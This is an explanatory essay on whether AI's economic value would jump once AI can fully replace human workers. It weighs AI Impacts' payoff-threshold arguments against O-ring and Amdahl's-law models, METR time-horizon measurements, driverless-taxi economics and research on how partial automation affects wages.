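# Payoff thresholds and the value jump when AI can fully replace human workers

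## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

A payoff threshold is a level of capability at which a technology's value rises far more than it did for equal improvements just below that level. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect such a threshold at the point where machines can fully replace human workers. They argue that AI that does most of a job is worth little, while AI that does all of it is worth a great deal, so economic or strategic value will jump when AI matches people on complete tasks. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument. Much of the dispute is about what a half-automated job is worth and to whom, which is an ordinary question in labour economics. The answer affects how much warning the world would get before AI changed it.

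AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, states the argument compactly in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). The page collects eleven reasons for expecting a sudden advance around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Katja Grace started the collection to make some headway on whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world, as she explained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018). Two of the eleven reasons concern value.

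Under "payoff thresholds", AI Impacts points out that smooth technical progress can still produce an abrupt change in something people care about. Its example is boats that gradually improve until one can reach the next island. If the island is 50 kilometres away, crews whose boats have a range of 30, 40 or even 49 kilometres earn nothing from trading there, and their earnings jump once the range reaches 50. Range is a *capability measure*, which tracks what a system can do. The crew's earnings from trade are a *value measure*, which tracks what that performance is worth to someone.

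The "human-competition threshold" entry gives a reason to expect this of AI in particular. Even if no level of intelligence is special in nature, humans dominate the world, so going from slightly worse than a person to slightly better could greatly increase an AI's value. A robot mower that cuts grass slightly worse than the teenager next door goes unused, but a small improvement is enough for it to take over the job. AI Impacts notes that technologies often overtake one another but rarely overtake something as widespread and important as humans.

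AI Impacts judged both arguments weak. It replied to the general argument about payoff thresholds that developers put more effort into reaching any level that pays well, which uses up much of the gain, that it knew of few large leaps in practice, and that even if value often leapt, someone would still have to explain why it would do so for AGI. It replied to the argument about human competition that people vary widely in skill, so "competing with humans" marks no single point. Even compared with one particular person, a machine will be better at some tasks and worse at others, which blurs the threshold unless somebody has to hire one or the other outright. The group said it would reconsider if human ability turned out to span a very narrow range in some respect that matters everywhere.

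Grace also called the wider question open on the AI Impacts page, and admitted she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about it disagreed with her. AI Impacts last revised the page in May 2020, when there was little data on AI doing office work, so its conclusion rests on theory and the history of other technologies.

### The premises

Neither entry spells out its steps. Filling them in gives four premises:

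1. The capability of AI systems rises smoothly.
2. Partial automation, in which machines do some tasks of a job and a person does or checks the rest, is worth little.
3. Full replacement, in which machines do every task of a job and need no person to complete or check it, is worth a great deal.
4. The step from the best partial automation to full replacement is small in capability.

If all four premises hold, value leaps when AI takes that small step. None of the premises supports a leap in AI capability itself, and premise 1 rules one out, though some readers conclude that one will follow.

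Premise 2 is the surprising one, and people have defended it in different ways. AI Impacts, trying to reconstruct why anyone would think AGI cannot come in a useful but low-quality form, compared such a form to half a word processor, which is real progress towards a word processor but no use to a typist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his defence on the work of fitting AI into a firm. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that firms must rebuild workflows and infrastructure before they get much out of intermediate models. A "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company much as a new employee does, would need far less of this. If firms are still integrating the intermediate models when the drop-in worker arrives, the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous". On this account the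 weaker models do have value, but firms have not yet extracted it. The jump would be smaller if the drop-in worker came later, because firms would have extracted more of that value by then.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dismissed slow adoption as an excuse and argued that current models lack the capabilities that broad economic value requires. He wrote that building in a fixed set of skills can't automate even a single job. He had earlier identified one missing capability as continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he called its absence a major bottleneck that would last for years, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly took a different view two months later. Patel's diagnosis may support a jump in value, but it fits poorly with premises 1 and 4. If full replacement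 depends on a missing ability that arrives all at once, the jump in capability explains the jump in value, and the argument from payoff thresholds is unnecessary.

AI Impacts countered that people rarely have to replace a worker all at once. Drivers were using computers to navigate long before any car could drive itself, so self-driving cars will bring no sudden improvement in navigation. It conceded that some strengths can't be used this way. If a computer reacts quickly but steers dangerously, a human driver can't benefit from its fast reactions. In *arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued more generally that a cruder AGI is easier to build and would have almost as big an impact. He thinks this reasoning has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. If he is right, AI will already be worth a lot before it can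 fully replace workers, and the jump in value at full replacement will be small.

Premise 4 is about distance, which depends on how you measure capability. Premise 3 sounds the safest, but "a great deal" means different things for an employer and for a whole economy.

### The vocabulary of work

A *task* is one piece of work with its own result, such as kneading a batch of dough in a bakery, and a *job* is the bundle of tasks the bakery pays one worker to do. The bakery has *partial automation* if a mixer kneads the dough while the baker shapes, bakes and inspects the loaves. It would have *full replacement* if machines turned flour into wrapped bread with nobody tending them or checking the loaves. *Reliability* is the probability that a worker or machine completes a task or job correctly, so an oven that spoils two loaves in every hundred has a reliability of 98 per cent.

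Two inputs are *complements* if more of one makes the other more valuable, as a second oven does for a second baker. They are *substitutes* if one can stand in for the other, as margarine can for butter. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two inputs, divided by the percentage change in relative price that caused it. If σ is 0.5 and butter becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to flour, a bakery uses about 5 per cent less butter per kilo of flour. In the usual models, a fixed supply of one input limits output, however much of the other the bakery buys, only when σ is below 1. Extra flour, for example, will not make up for a shortage of yeast. Economists apply the same measure to tasks.

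A *weak link* is a task whose low output or quality limits the output of the whole. For example, an oven that burns every loaf ruins the bread no matter how well the bakers knead the dough.

### Jump, steep rise and kink

On a graph of value against capability, a *jump* is a break in the line, which stops at the threshold and starts again higher up. An exam with a pass mark of 50 works like this, since a candidate with 49 gets no certificate and a candidate with 50 gets one. In a *steep rise*, the line is unbroken but climbs very fast over a short stretch, like the count of popped kernels in a pan of popcorn. In a *kink*, value doesn't jump at the threshold, but the slope changes there. A phone bill has a kink if it stays flat until the customer has used up the monthly allowance and then grows with every further minute.

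Let V(c) be the value of a system with capability c, and let c* be the threshold. At a jump, the difference between the values just below and just above c* does not shrink to zero as the two points get closer together. In a steep rise, V is continuous and its slope V′(c) is large but finite. At a kink, V is also continuous, but V′ has different values below and above c*. A payoff threshold can take any of these shapes if the change is big enough, but a kink does not produce a leap in value.

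Everything above concerns how value changes with capability, whereas a *discontinuity* in AI Impacts' sense concerns change over time. It is an advance well above a measure's past trend, sized by how many years of past progress it puts the measure ahead of that trend. If a child who has grown 5 centimetres a year grows 15 in one year, that is three years' growth in one, a discontinuity of two years. The chain rule connects the two kinds of change, dV/dt = V′(c) × dc/dt. Value can surge in a given year because the value curve is steep at that point, or because capability grew unusually fast where the slope is ordinary. We can't tell which happened from a record of value alone.

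AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 with a new development. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of more than ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred years as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly breaks with a well-established trend. It excludes points with fewer than two earlier ones, because they have no trend to break. It also excludes cases where a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once.

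The analyst's choice of trend can determine whether progress counts as discontinuous. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds eleven discontinuities of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 if the expected trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is a hyperbola, which curves upward more sharply. This matters for AI because people already disagree about the shape of the underlying trend.

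The same investigation includes real examples of these shapes. Two look like jumps. Nuclear weapons delivered roughly 7,000 years of past progress at once in energy released per weight of explosive, and the Eiffel Tower delivered roughly 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built. Land speed records look more like a kink. They show no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single linear trend, but around the first jet-propelled car the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. A forecast of AI from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is an example of a steep but unbroken rise. It estimates that going from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of tasks to AI that could do all of them takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. In the median run of its model, that increase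 takes three years.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one measure. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common they are.

AI Impacts excludes measures that go from zero to one. In its own example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production, which its method would count as infinitely many years of progress. Every measure that starts at zero makes this jump once, and the jump isn't evidence about whether progress already under way tends to break its trend. The exclusion matters for full replacement because the number of jobs that machines do from start to finish also starts at zero. The first such job would count as an infinite leap even if it saved the employer only ten dollars.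 AI Impacts instead looks at a broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, which would also move if a new kind of AI really mattered.

### Whose value

To an employer, the value of a machine is the profit it adds, which is the wages saved plus the extra output, minus the cost of the machine and of checking its work. The choice can be all or nothing, because a firm either keeps a person in the post or does not. AI Impacts allowed that competition with a single person might have a threshold under a similar condition.

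For the whole economy, the measure is total output, which rises more smoothly than a single employer's gains because it adds up many employers. Suppose that 1,000 jobs are automated at an even pace over ten years, and that each yields an extra $50,000 a year once a machine takes over. Each employer sees a jump, but the combined yearly gain rises steadily by $5 million each year. The total would jump only if many jobs were automated at about the same time, or if the jobs depended on one another so heavily that the last few held back all the rest. Part of an employer's saving is also a worker's lost wage, so firms can gain a lot while output gains little.

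A party in a contest cares about its chance of winning. AI Impacts had this in mind when it listed "ability to take over the world" next to economic value. That chance depends on the party's position relative to a rival, and a slight edge can decide the entire prize, as a hundredth of a second can in a sprint final. The result isn't smoothed by averaging over thousands of separate decisions. These versions of the argument therefore need different evidence. A company replacing its whole call centre is evidence about employers, but very little evidence about national output or war.

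### Why a leap would matter

A sudden leap would give less warning and might favour one actor. AI Impacts writes that a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, or for a single deployment to matter more than all the others. How much planning those scenarios deserve depends on how likely a discontinuity is. In its historical investigation, AI Impacts writes that advanced AI arriving amid a large discontinuity would arguably be more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. Researchers would then do better to study how to prepare, or how to get some warning, than to predict a date by extrapolating current trends. *arguments about fast takeoff* describes two situations in which people may be making their plans, a world that AI has already transformed or one that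 looks much like 2018 except that somebody is about to win.

How much warning people get depends on whether only the value of AI jumps or its capability jumps too. If capability climbs smoothly and only value jumps, people who watch revenue or employment will get little warning, but those who test the systems directly could see the threshold approaching, provided they know where it is. If capability also jumps, the tests will not help much either. A sharp threshold also favours whoever crosses it first, because that actor collects the whole gain while rivals with nearly equal systems collect almost none until they cross it too. Grace thinks someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considers that less likely.

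## Why doing most of a job can be worth little

According to Premise 2, a machine that does nine-tenths of a job often saves far less than nine-tenths of the wage. One reason is that a single mistake can ruin everything else the machine did well. Economists have had a model of this since the 1990s.

### When one mistake spoils the job

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind of seal, the O-ring, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this sort of failure. Making a product takes n tasks, one worker does each task, and expected output (leaving out capital) is

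y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Each q is a worker's quality, meaning the average share of the product's full value that the worker preserves. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or someone who always leaves a flaw that takes 5 per cent off the price. Kremer assumes that one worker's mistakes are independent of another's, and that a firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

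Because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. In a job of 20 tasks, raising one task's chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent makes the whole job 1.5 percentage points more likely to go right if the other 19 tasks are at 95 per cent, and 3.9 points more likely if they are at 99.9 per cent. Kremer used this property to explain why small differences in skill could produce huge differences in income between countries. For automation, it similarly implies that the same small improvement adds more value the closer a system already is to doing every task well.

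Suppose an insurer wants a machine to handle claims without human supervision. Each claim takes 20 steps, and one bad step ruins it. A correct claim is worth 100 to the insurer, while an unnoticed failure costs 900 in wrong payments, complaints and repair work. If R is the reliability of the whole job, the average claim is worth 100R − 900(1 − R). The insurer breaks even when R is 90 per cent, which requires each step to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

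| Reliability per step | Reliability of the whole job | Average value of an unattended claim |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −542 |
| 99% | 82% | −82 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 80 |

The insurer would lose 82 on every claim it left to a system that gets 99 steps in 100 right. It could recover some of the value by paying a person to review the claims. Without review, the insurer is better off not using the system.

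This is good support for premise 2, although the value climbs steeply from a threshold rather than jumping. An insurer that can refuse to use the machine gets zero from it at any reliability below the break-even point, which is about 99.5 per cent per step. Just above that point, each extra tenth of a percentage point per step adds about 18 to the value of a claim.

The break-even point also depends heavily on how much a failure loses. If a success gains G and a failure loses L, unattended use is worthwhile once the success rate R exceeds L/(G + L). A drafting tool that saves 100 with each good draft and loses 10 with each discarded one needs to succeed only about 9 per cent of the time. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* pairs Kremer's jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. In foolproof work,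 an employer can run more copies of a mediocre system, so partial competence is useful from the start.

Even where failure is expensive, multiplying the success rates of each step can exaggerate the problem. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, mentions research that puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks between 0.5 and 1 per cent. At those rates, a person would complete 20 steps without a slip only 82 to 90 per cent of the time, so by the insurer's arithmetic human clerks would barely break even or would lose money. Employers still hire clerks, presumably in part because people notice and fix many of their slips. Likewise, a system that is 95 per cent reliable per step but catches and repairs nine in ten of its own mistakes is effectively 99.5 per cent reliable per step.

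In Kremer's variant of the O-ring model for work done in stages, workers can spot defects before anyone wastes more effort on them. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. The best workers end up at the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most work. A firm that follows this logic would automate the early stages first and keep people at the end, so partial automation has some value even in O-ring production.

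### The time limit set by the human part

A job can go right every time and still move at the pace of the person who does the rest of it. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that the machine takes over, and s is how many times as fast as a person the machine is at that share. The person's part still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the machine's part shrinks from p to p/s. Suppose a job used to take 40 hours and the machine is 1,000 times as fast as a person.

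| Share automated (p) | Human time left | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 hours | 4 hours 2 minutes | about 10 |
| 0.99 | 24 minutes | 26 minutes | about 91 |
| 0.999 | 2.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes | about 500 |
| 1 | none | 2.4 minutes | 1,000 |

If a machine can do the tasks that take up 90% of a job's time (p = 0.9), even infinite speed on those tasks could not make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Nearly all of the machine's speed is wasted because the person's remaining 10% still takes as long as before.

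Still, a tenfold speed-up is worth a lot. An accountant and her employer would be delighted if she could finish ten sets of books in the time that one used to take. Amdahl's law supports premise 2 only in the sense that a tenfold speed-up is small compared with the thousandfold speed-up from full automation. The law also doesn't produce a jump, because the speed-up rises continuously as p approaches 1, and automating the last thousandth of the work only doubles it.

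A jump does appear once we count waiting time, which the law leaves out. Suppose the person's only remaining duty is a 2.4-minute approval, but the job always finishes in the evening and waits 16 hours for her to arrive. Cutting her part to one minute changes almost nothing, because the wait stays the same. Removing her part cuts the total from more than 16 hours to 2.4 minutes, a speed-up of about 400 times. This matters in work where speed is valuable, such as repairing a network under attack, but nobody would pay much to get a set of annual accounts one night sooner.

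The tasks that still need people can also be spread throughout a job. OpenAI's coding agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer. The November 2026 update of the company's *Research acceleration* reports that they succeeded on their own 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and failures were independent, the agents would complete all three unaided only about 7 per cent of the time. OpenAI concludes that people remain a core part of its research.

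### One missing skill, many idle strengths

Under the heading "uneven skills", AI Impacts gives another reason why value might arrive late and all at once. To replace a person at a task, a system needs a minimum level of every ability the task requires. Abilities improve at different speeds, so by the time the slowest one reaches its minimum, others will be far above human level. For instance, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve abruptly when such cars become common.

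AI Impacts makes the argument about progress in particular abilities, but it also applies to value. A system that prepares tax returns might read receipts a thousand times as fast as an accountant, cost almost nothing to run, and copy itself onto as many computers as the firm can rent, but be unable to tell when a client has left out something important. As long as an accountant has to check every file for omissions, she sets the speed and most of the cost. Once the system can find omissions itself, the firm can process every client's return the night before the deadline. That last improvement might be modest, but it lets the firm take full advantage of the system's speed, low cost and ability to be copied.

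In the simplest version of this, the system is worth nothing until its weakest ability reaches its minimum, and after that its value depends on all the other abilities. The value then jumps even if every ability improves gradually. This requires a hard minimum. If each improvement in the system's questions lets the accountant skip a few more files, the firm benefits from the system's speed gradually.

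AI Impacts' reply about car navigation applies to bicycles too, since carmakers already sell automatic emergency braking that detects cyclists while a person drives. AI Impacts also doubts the argument for a more general reason. If the argument were right, the same kind of jump should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large discontinuities seem to be rare. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if it turned out to have missed many of them. It admits this is possible, because they may look like ordinary cases of something going from zero to one, or occur in things that are hard to measure.

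AI Impacts doubts that copying AI software can create a discontinuity, though it thinks copying may amplify one that exists for some other reason. Some people argue that because software is easy to copy, the first AGI would soon become a huge number of AGIs, and that this would be a discontinuity in itself. AI Impacts replies that a new audio player can also spread to millions of computers, but on each one it usually replaces a slightly worse audio player. Similarly, if hundreds of copies of the old AI were already helping the tax firm's accountants, the new version would add less than if the old one sat unused.

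### What reliability costs: METR's time horizons

METR's measurements show how quickly the tasks that current AI systems can handle get shorter as the required reliability rises. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, using estimates where it has no reliable times. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

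In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, had a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only a little over an hour. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post that relays METR's results, gives its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

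The two horizons come from a single fitted curve. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, METR gives the horizon at any success rate r as

horizon at r = h × (1/r − 1)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6's horizons imply a β of roughly 0.6. With that value, the formula shows that a model with even odds on 12-hour tasks would meet the insurer's 90 per cent requirement only on tasks of up to about a quarter of an hour. At 99 per cent, the limit is less than half a minute, though that figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the results would be too sensitive to the method and to any broken tasks.

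Even the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons partly comes from METR's method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the type of curve METR fits too shallow, pushing the 80 per cent horizon down and the 50 per cent horizon up. METR tested this by refitting the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 per cent horizon rose to over 2 hours, reducing the gap from about elevenfold to about fourfold. Errors in the human times probably widen the gap too, since METR estimates that a single person's time is often off by a factor of two or three.

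The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

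Each doubling of the horizon also doesn't represent an equal amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.6's gap, from about one hour to twelve, can't be an artefact of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, because it lies in a range where longer tasks really are harder.

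Another reason not to read an 80 per cent horizon as the chance of success on each attempt is that failures cluster in particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results don't fit the independence assumption in the 20-step example. An employer that can tell in advance which tasks the system always gets right can hand over those and keep the others, but one that can't tell has to treat them all as risky.

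METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes failure expensive. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that very few of them punish mistakes, citing METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The insurer above would lose 400 per claim at a 50 per cent success rate and 100 at 80 per cent, even though getting half the tasks in a test suite right may be impressive. METR warns that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and have no such scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the results as a whole.

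METR published newer evidence in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

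AI performs worse on real work inside AI companies than on the older test suite. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates that these task lengths are 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's results would suggest.

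Part of that difference comes from how human time is measured. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work might be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap. So the demand for reliability and the messiness of real work both reduce what an employer can safely hand over, though it is hard to say how much each contributes. But OpenAI's figures rose a good deal in seven months, which suggests continuing progress rather than a fixed limit.

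### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Driving is a clear example of the difference between doing most of a job and doing all of it. A driver-assistance system can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front, so it may do nearly all the steering and braking on a long motorway trip. A taxi firm that buys the system still pays the driver for the whole trip, because she has to watch the road throughout in case she must take over within a second or two at any moment.

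Amdahl's law applies here, but p is easy to misread. The computer does perhaps 99 per cent of the steering, but p is the share of paid time that the firm gets back, which is zero because the driver can't make a delivery or answer customers' emails between emergencies. Assistance may make the trip safer or less tiring, which is why private motorists pay for it, but it doesn't save a taxi firm any wages.

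A firm can remove the driver only when the system is reliable enough for the firm to bear its failures. Suppose removing the driver saves $10 a trip and a serious crash costs $1 million. By the formula L/(G + L), the firm breaks even at about one crash in 100,000 trips. A driver-assistance system can be far less reliable and still sell well, because the driver catches most of its mistakes. Good assistance can therefore be on the market for years before any firm can remove the driver.

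Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began offering the public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel around Phoenix in 2020. Strictly speaking, the service is still only partly automated, because people work behind the scenes. Remote staff advise a car when its software can't interpret a road closure, and they talk to passengers who need help. Other workers fetch stranded cars, clean them and charge them.

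That matters for premise 2, because the firm gets most of the wage saving while it still employs helpers. Say a driver costs $25 an hour and a remote helper costs $30. With one helper per car, the firm loses $5 an hour per car compared with an ordinary taxi. With one helper for two cars it saves $10, with one for five it saves $19, and with one for twenty it saves $23.50. Removing the last helper would add only another $1.50. The big change comes when a helper no longer has to attend to one car for the whole trip, well before the system can run without people.

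These savings leave out the cost of sensors, computers, depots and insurance. If those add $12 an hour, the firm loses $2 an hour with one helper for two cars and makes $7 with one for five. The savings also leave out the cost of developing the system, which can use up much of the gain, as AI Impacts argued about payoff thresholds in general. In its example, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on a gun that was a hundred times as useful, so buyers would not get much better value for money. Likewise, a company that spends many years and a lot of money on removing the driver may see a jump in income per trip without a jump in its overall return.

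Taxi companies can also start with driverless cars on well-mapped streets in good weather and keep human drivers for other trips. They don't have to wait for a car that is safe "in all circumstances", as AI Impacts' bicycle example assumed they would. Each trip either has a driver or doesn't, so the saving on that trip comes all at once, but a company that adds neighbourhoods, night hours and rain one at a time will see its total savings rise much more gradually.

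## Why partial automation pays, and what happens at the switch

Most workers can use the time a machine saves them, unlike a driver who has to watch the road. An accountant whose software reads the receipts has more time to question her clients, and good questions make the whole tax return worth more. The main reply to premise 2 is that a machine that does part of a job makes the person's part more valuable if the two parts are complements.

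### What workers do with the time they save

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, keep Kremer's assumption that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, and add a worker who divides her time among the tasks. The algebra is short, as Imas shows in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* She has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours she spends on it. She does best to split her time evenly, which makes her output

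(a × h/n)ⁿ

If machines take over k of the tasks and do each with quality θ, she spreads the same hours over the other n − k tasks. Output becomes

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks and produces an output of 100. A machine then takes over one task and does it as well as she did. She now has 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the other three, which raises the quality of each by a third and total output to 237. The table also shows what happens if the machines are only 60 per cent as good as she was.

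| Tasks the machines do | Output, machines as good as she was | Output, machines 60% as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 237 | 142 |
| 2 | 400 | 144 |
| 3 | 400 | 86 |
| 4 | 100 | 13 |

Even the poor machines are worth using for one or two tasks, because the worker's extra output on her other tasks more than makes up for their weakness. Full replacement looks much worse. With the good machines, giving up the worker cuts output from 400 to 100, so it is profitable only if she costs the firm more than 300. The fourth machine would replace a worker who now spends eight hours on that task instead of two. Partial automation therefore raises the standard that full replacement must meet and makes the small step in premise 4 larger.

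The size of these gains depends on the unrealistic assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to the time spent. A person who spends four times as long on a form doesn't fill it in four times as well. The effect should be strong where more time improves the work, as with a difficult diagnosis. In routine work, the person would use the extra time to complete more jobs, and the firm would get the ordinary speed-up of Amdahl's law.

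The payoff from automating a task also depends on how many other tasks the worker has. Imas imagines a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs her afterwards, but if this is the last task left, the firm saves her whole wage. Firms will therefore try hardest to automate the last task, which supports premise 3. Imas worries more about long-haul lorry drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight.

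Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because machines increase the value of the tasks that still limit output. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) give historical evidence for this in *The Remainder Effect*. As looms took over more of the tasks of American cotton weavers in the nineteenth century, the labour time per yard of coarse cloth fell by 98 per cent. Each weaver tended more looms, her skill at the remaining tasks mattered more, and real pay rose substantially. They also found that, after a burst of investment in their own software, modern firms asked for more skills in job advertisements and offered most groups of workers higher pay.

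Other workers did less well. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two occupations that lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 per cent while their employment fell 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 per cent while their employment grew 175 per cent. In their lecture slides *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), they attribute such differences to which tasks machines take. If machines take the easy tasks, the job needs more expertise and pays better, but if they take the hard ones, more people can do the job and it pays less.

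So an employer's profits can understate what partial automation is worth, because some of the value goes to workers as higher pay and some to customers as lower prices. Lower prices also affect how many jobs remain, as Imas explains. If customers buy a lot more when the price falls, the firm may hire more people even though each produces more. Otherwise, it needs fewer people.

### Improving where AI is strong and where it is weak

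Pay also depends on what AI gets better at. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) studies an economy in which every problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and AI is better than people at one kind and worse at the other. The mechanism is clearest when machines attempt the problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a person. Her time is worth more if she is likely to solve them.

Suppose the AI passes 100 problems to a worker, and she can solve 60 of them. If the AI improves in its strong area, it may solve 20 problems that neither of them could solve before. She can then solve 60 of the remaining 80, and her pay rises. If the AI improves in its weak area instead, the 20 problems it no longer passes to her may be ones she could have solved. In that case, she can solve only 40 of the remaining 80, and her pay falls.

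That fall is certain only if people and machines can combine partial solutions, each supplying knowledge the other lacks. If they can share only complete solutions, an AI that improves in its weak area also stops passing people problems that they could never have solved alone. Ide and Talamàs show that pay can then rise, and that it does rise if the AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong area. They point out that existing studies of human-AI teams, such as those on diagnosing skin cancer, don't show whether the teams combine partial solutions or share only complete ones.

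The last obstacle to full replacement is always something AI is bad at. Where people and machines can combine partial solutions, we should expect pay to rise while AI gets better at what it already does well, and to fall as developers fix its weaknesses. Rising pay during partial automation is therefore a poor guide to later pay.

### The best of three options

The insurer in the earlier example could only use an unattended system or do without one. Now give it two more options. A human clerk earns it 40 per claim after wages and mistakes. Alternatively, the AI can handle the claim and a reviewer can check the result for 30. The reviewer catches every failure, so a failed claim earns nothing but doesn't cost the insurer 900. If R is the reliability of the whole job, the options are worth:

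- human clerk: 40
- AI with a reviewer: 100R − 30
- unattended AI: 100R − 900(1 − R), or 1,000R − 900

| Reliability of the whole job | Human clerk | AI with reviewer | Unattended AI | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 30 | −300 | 40 |
| 70% | 40 | 40 | −200 | 40 |
| 90% | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 96.7% | 40 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 99% | 40 | 69 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% | 40 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

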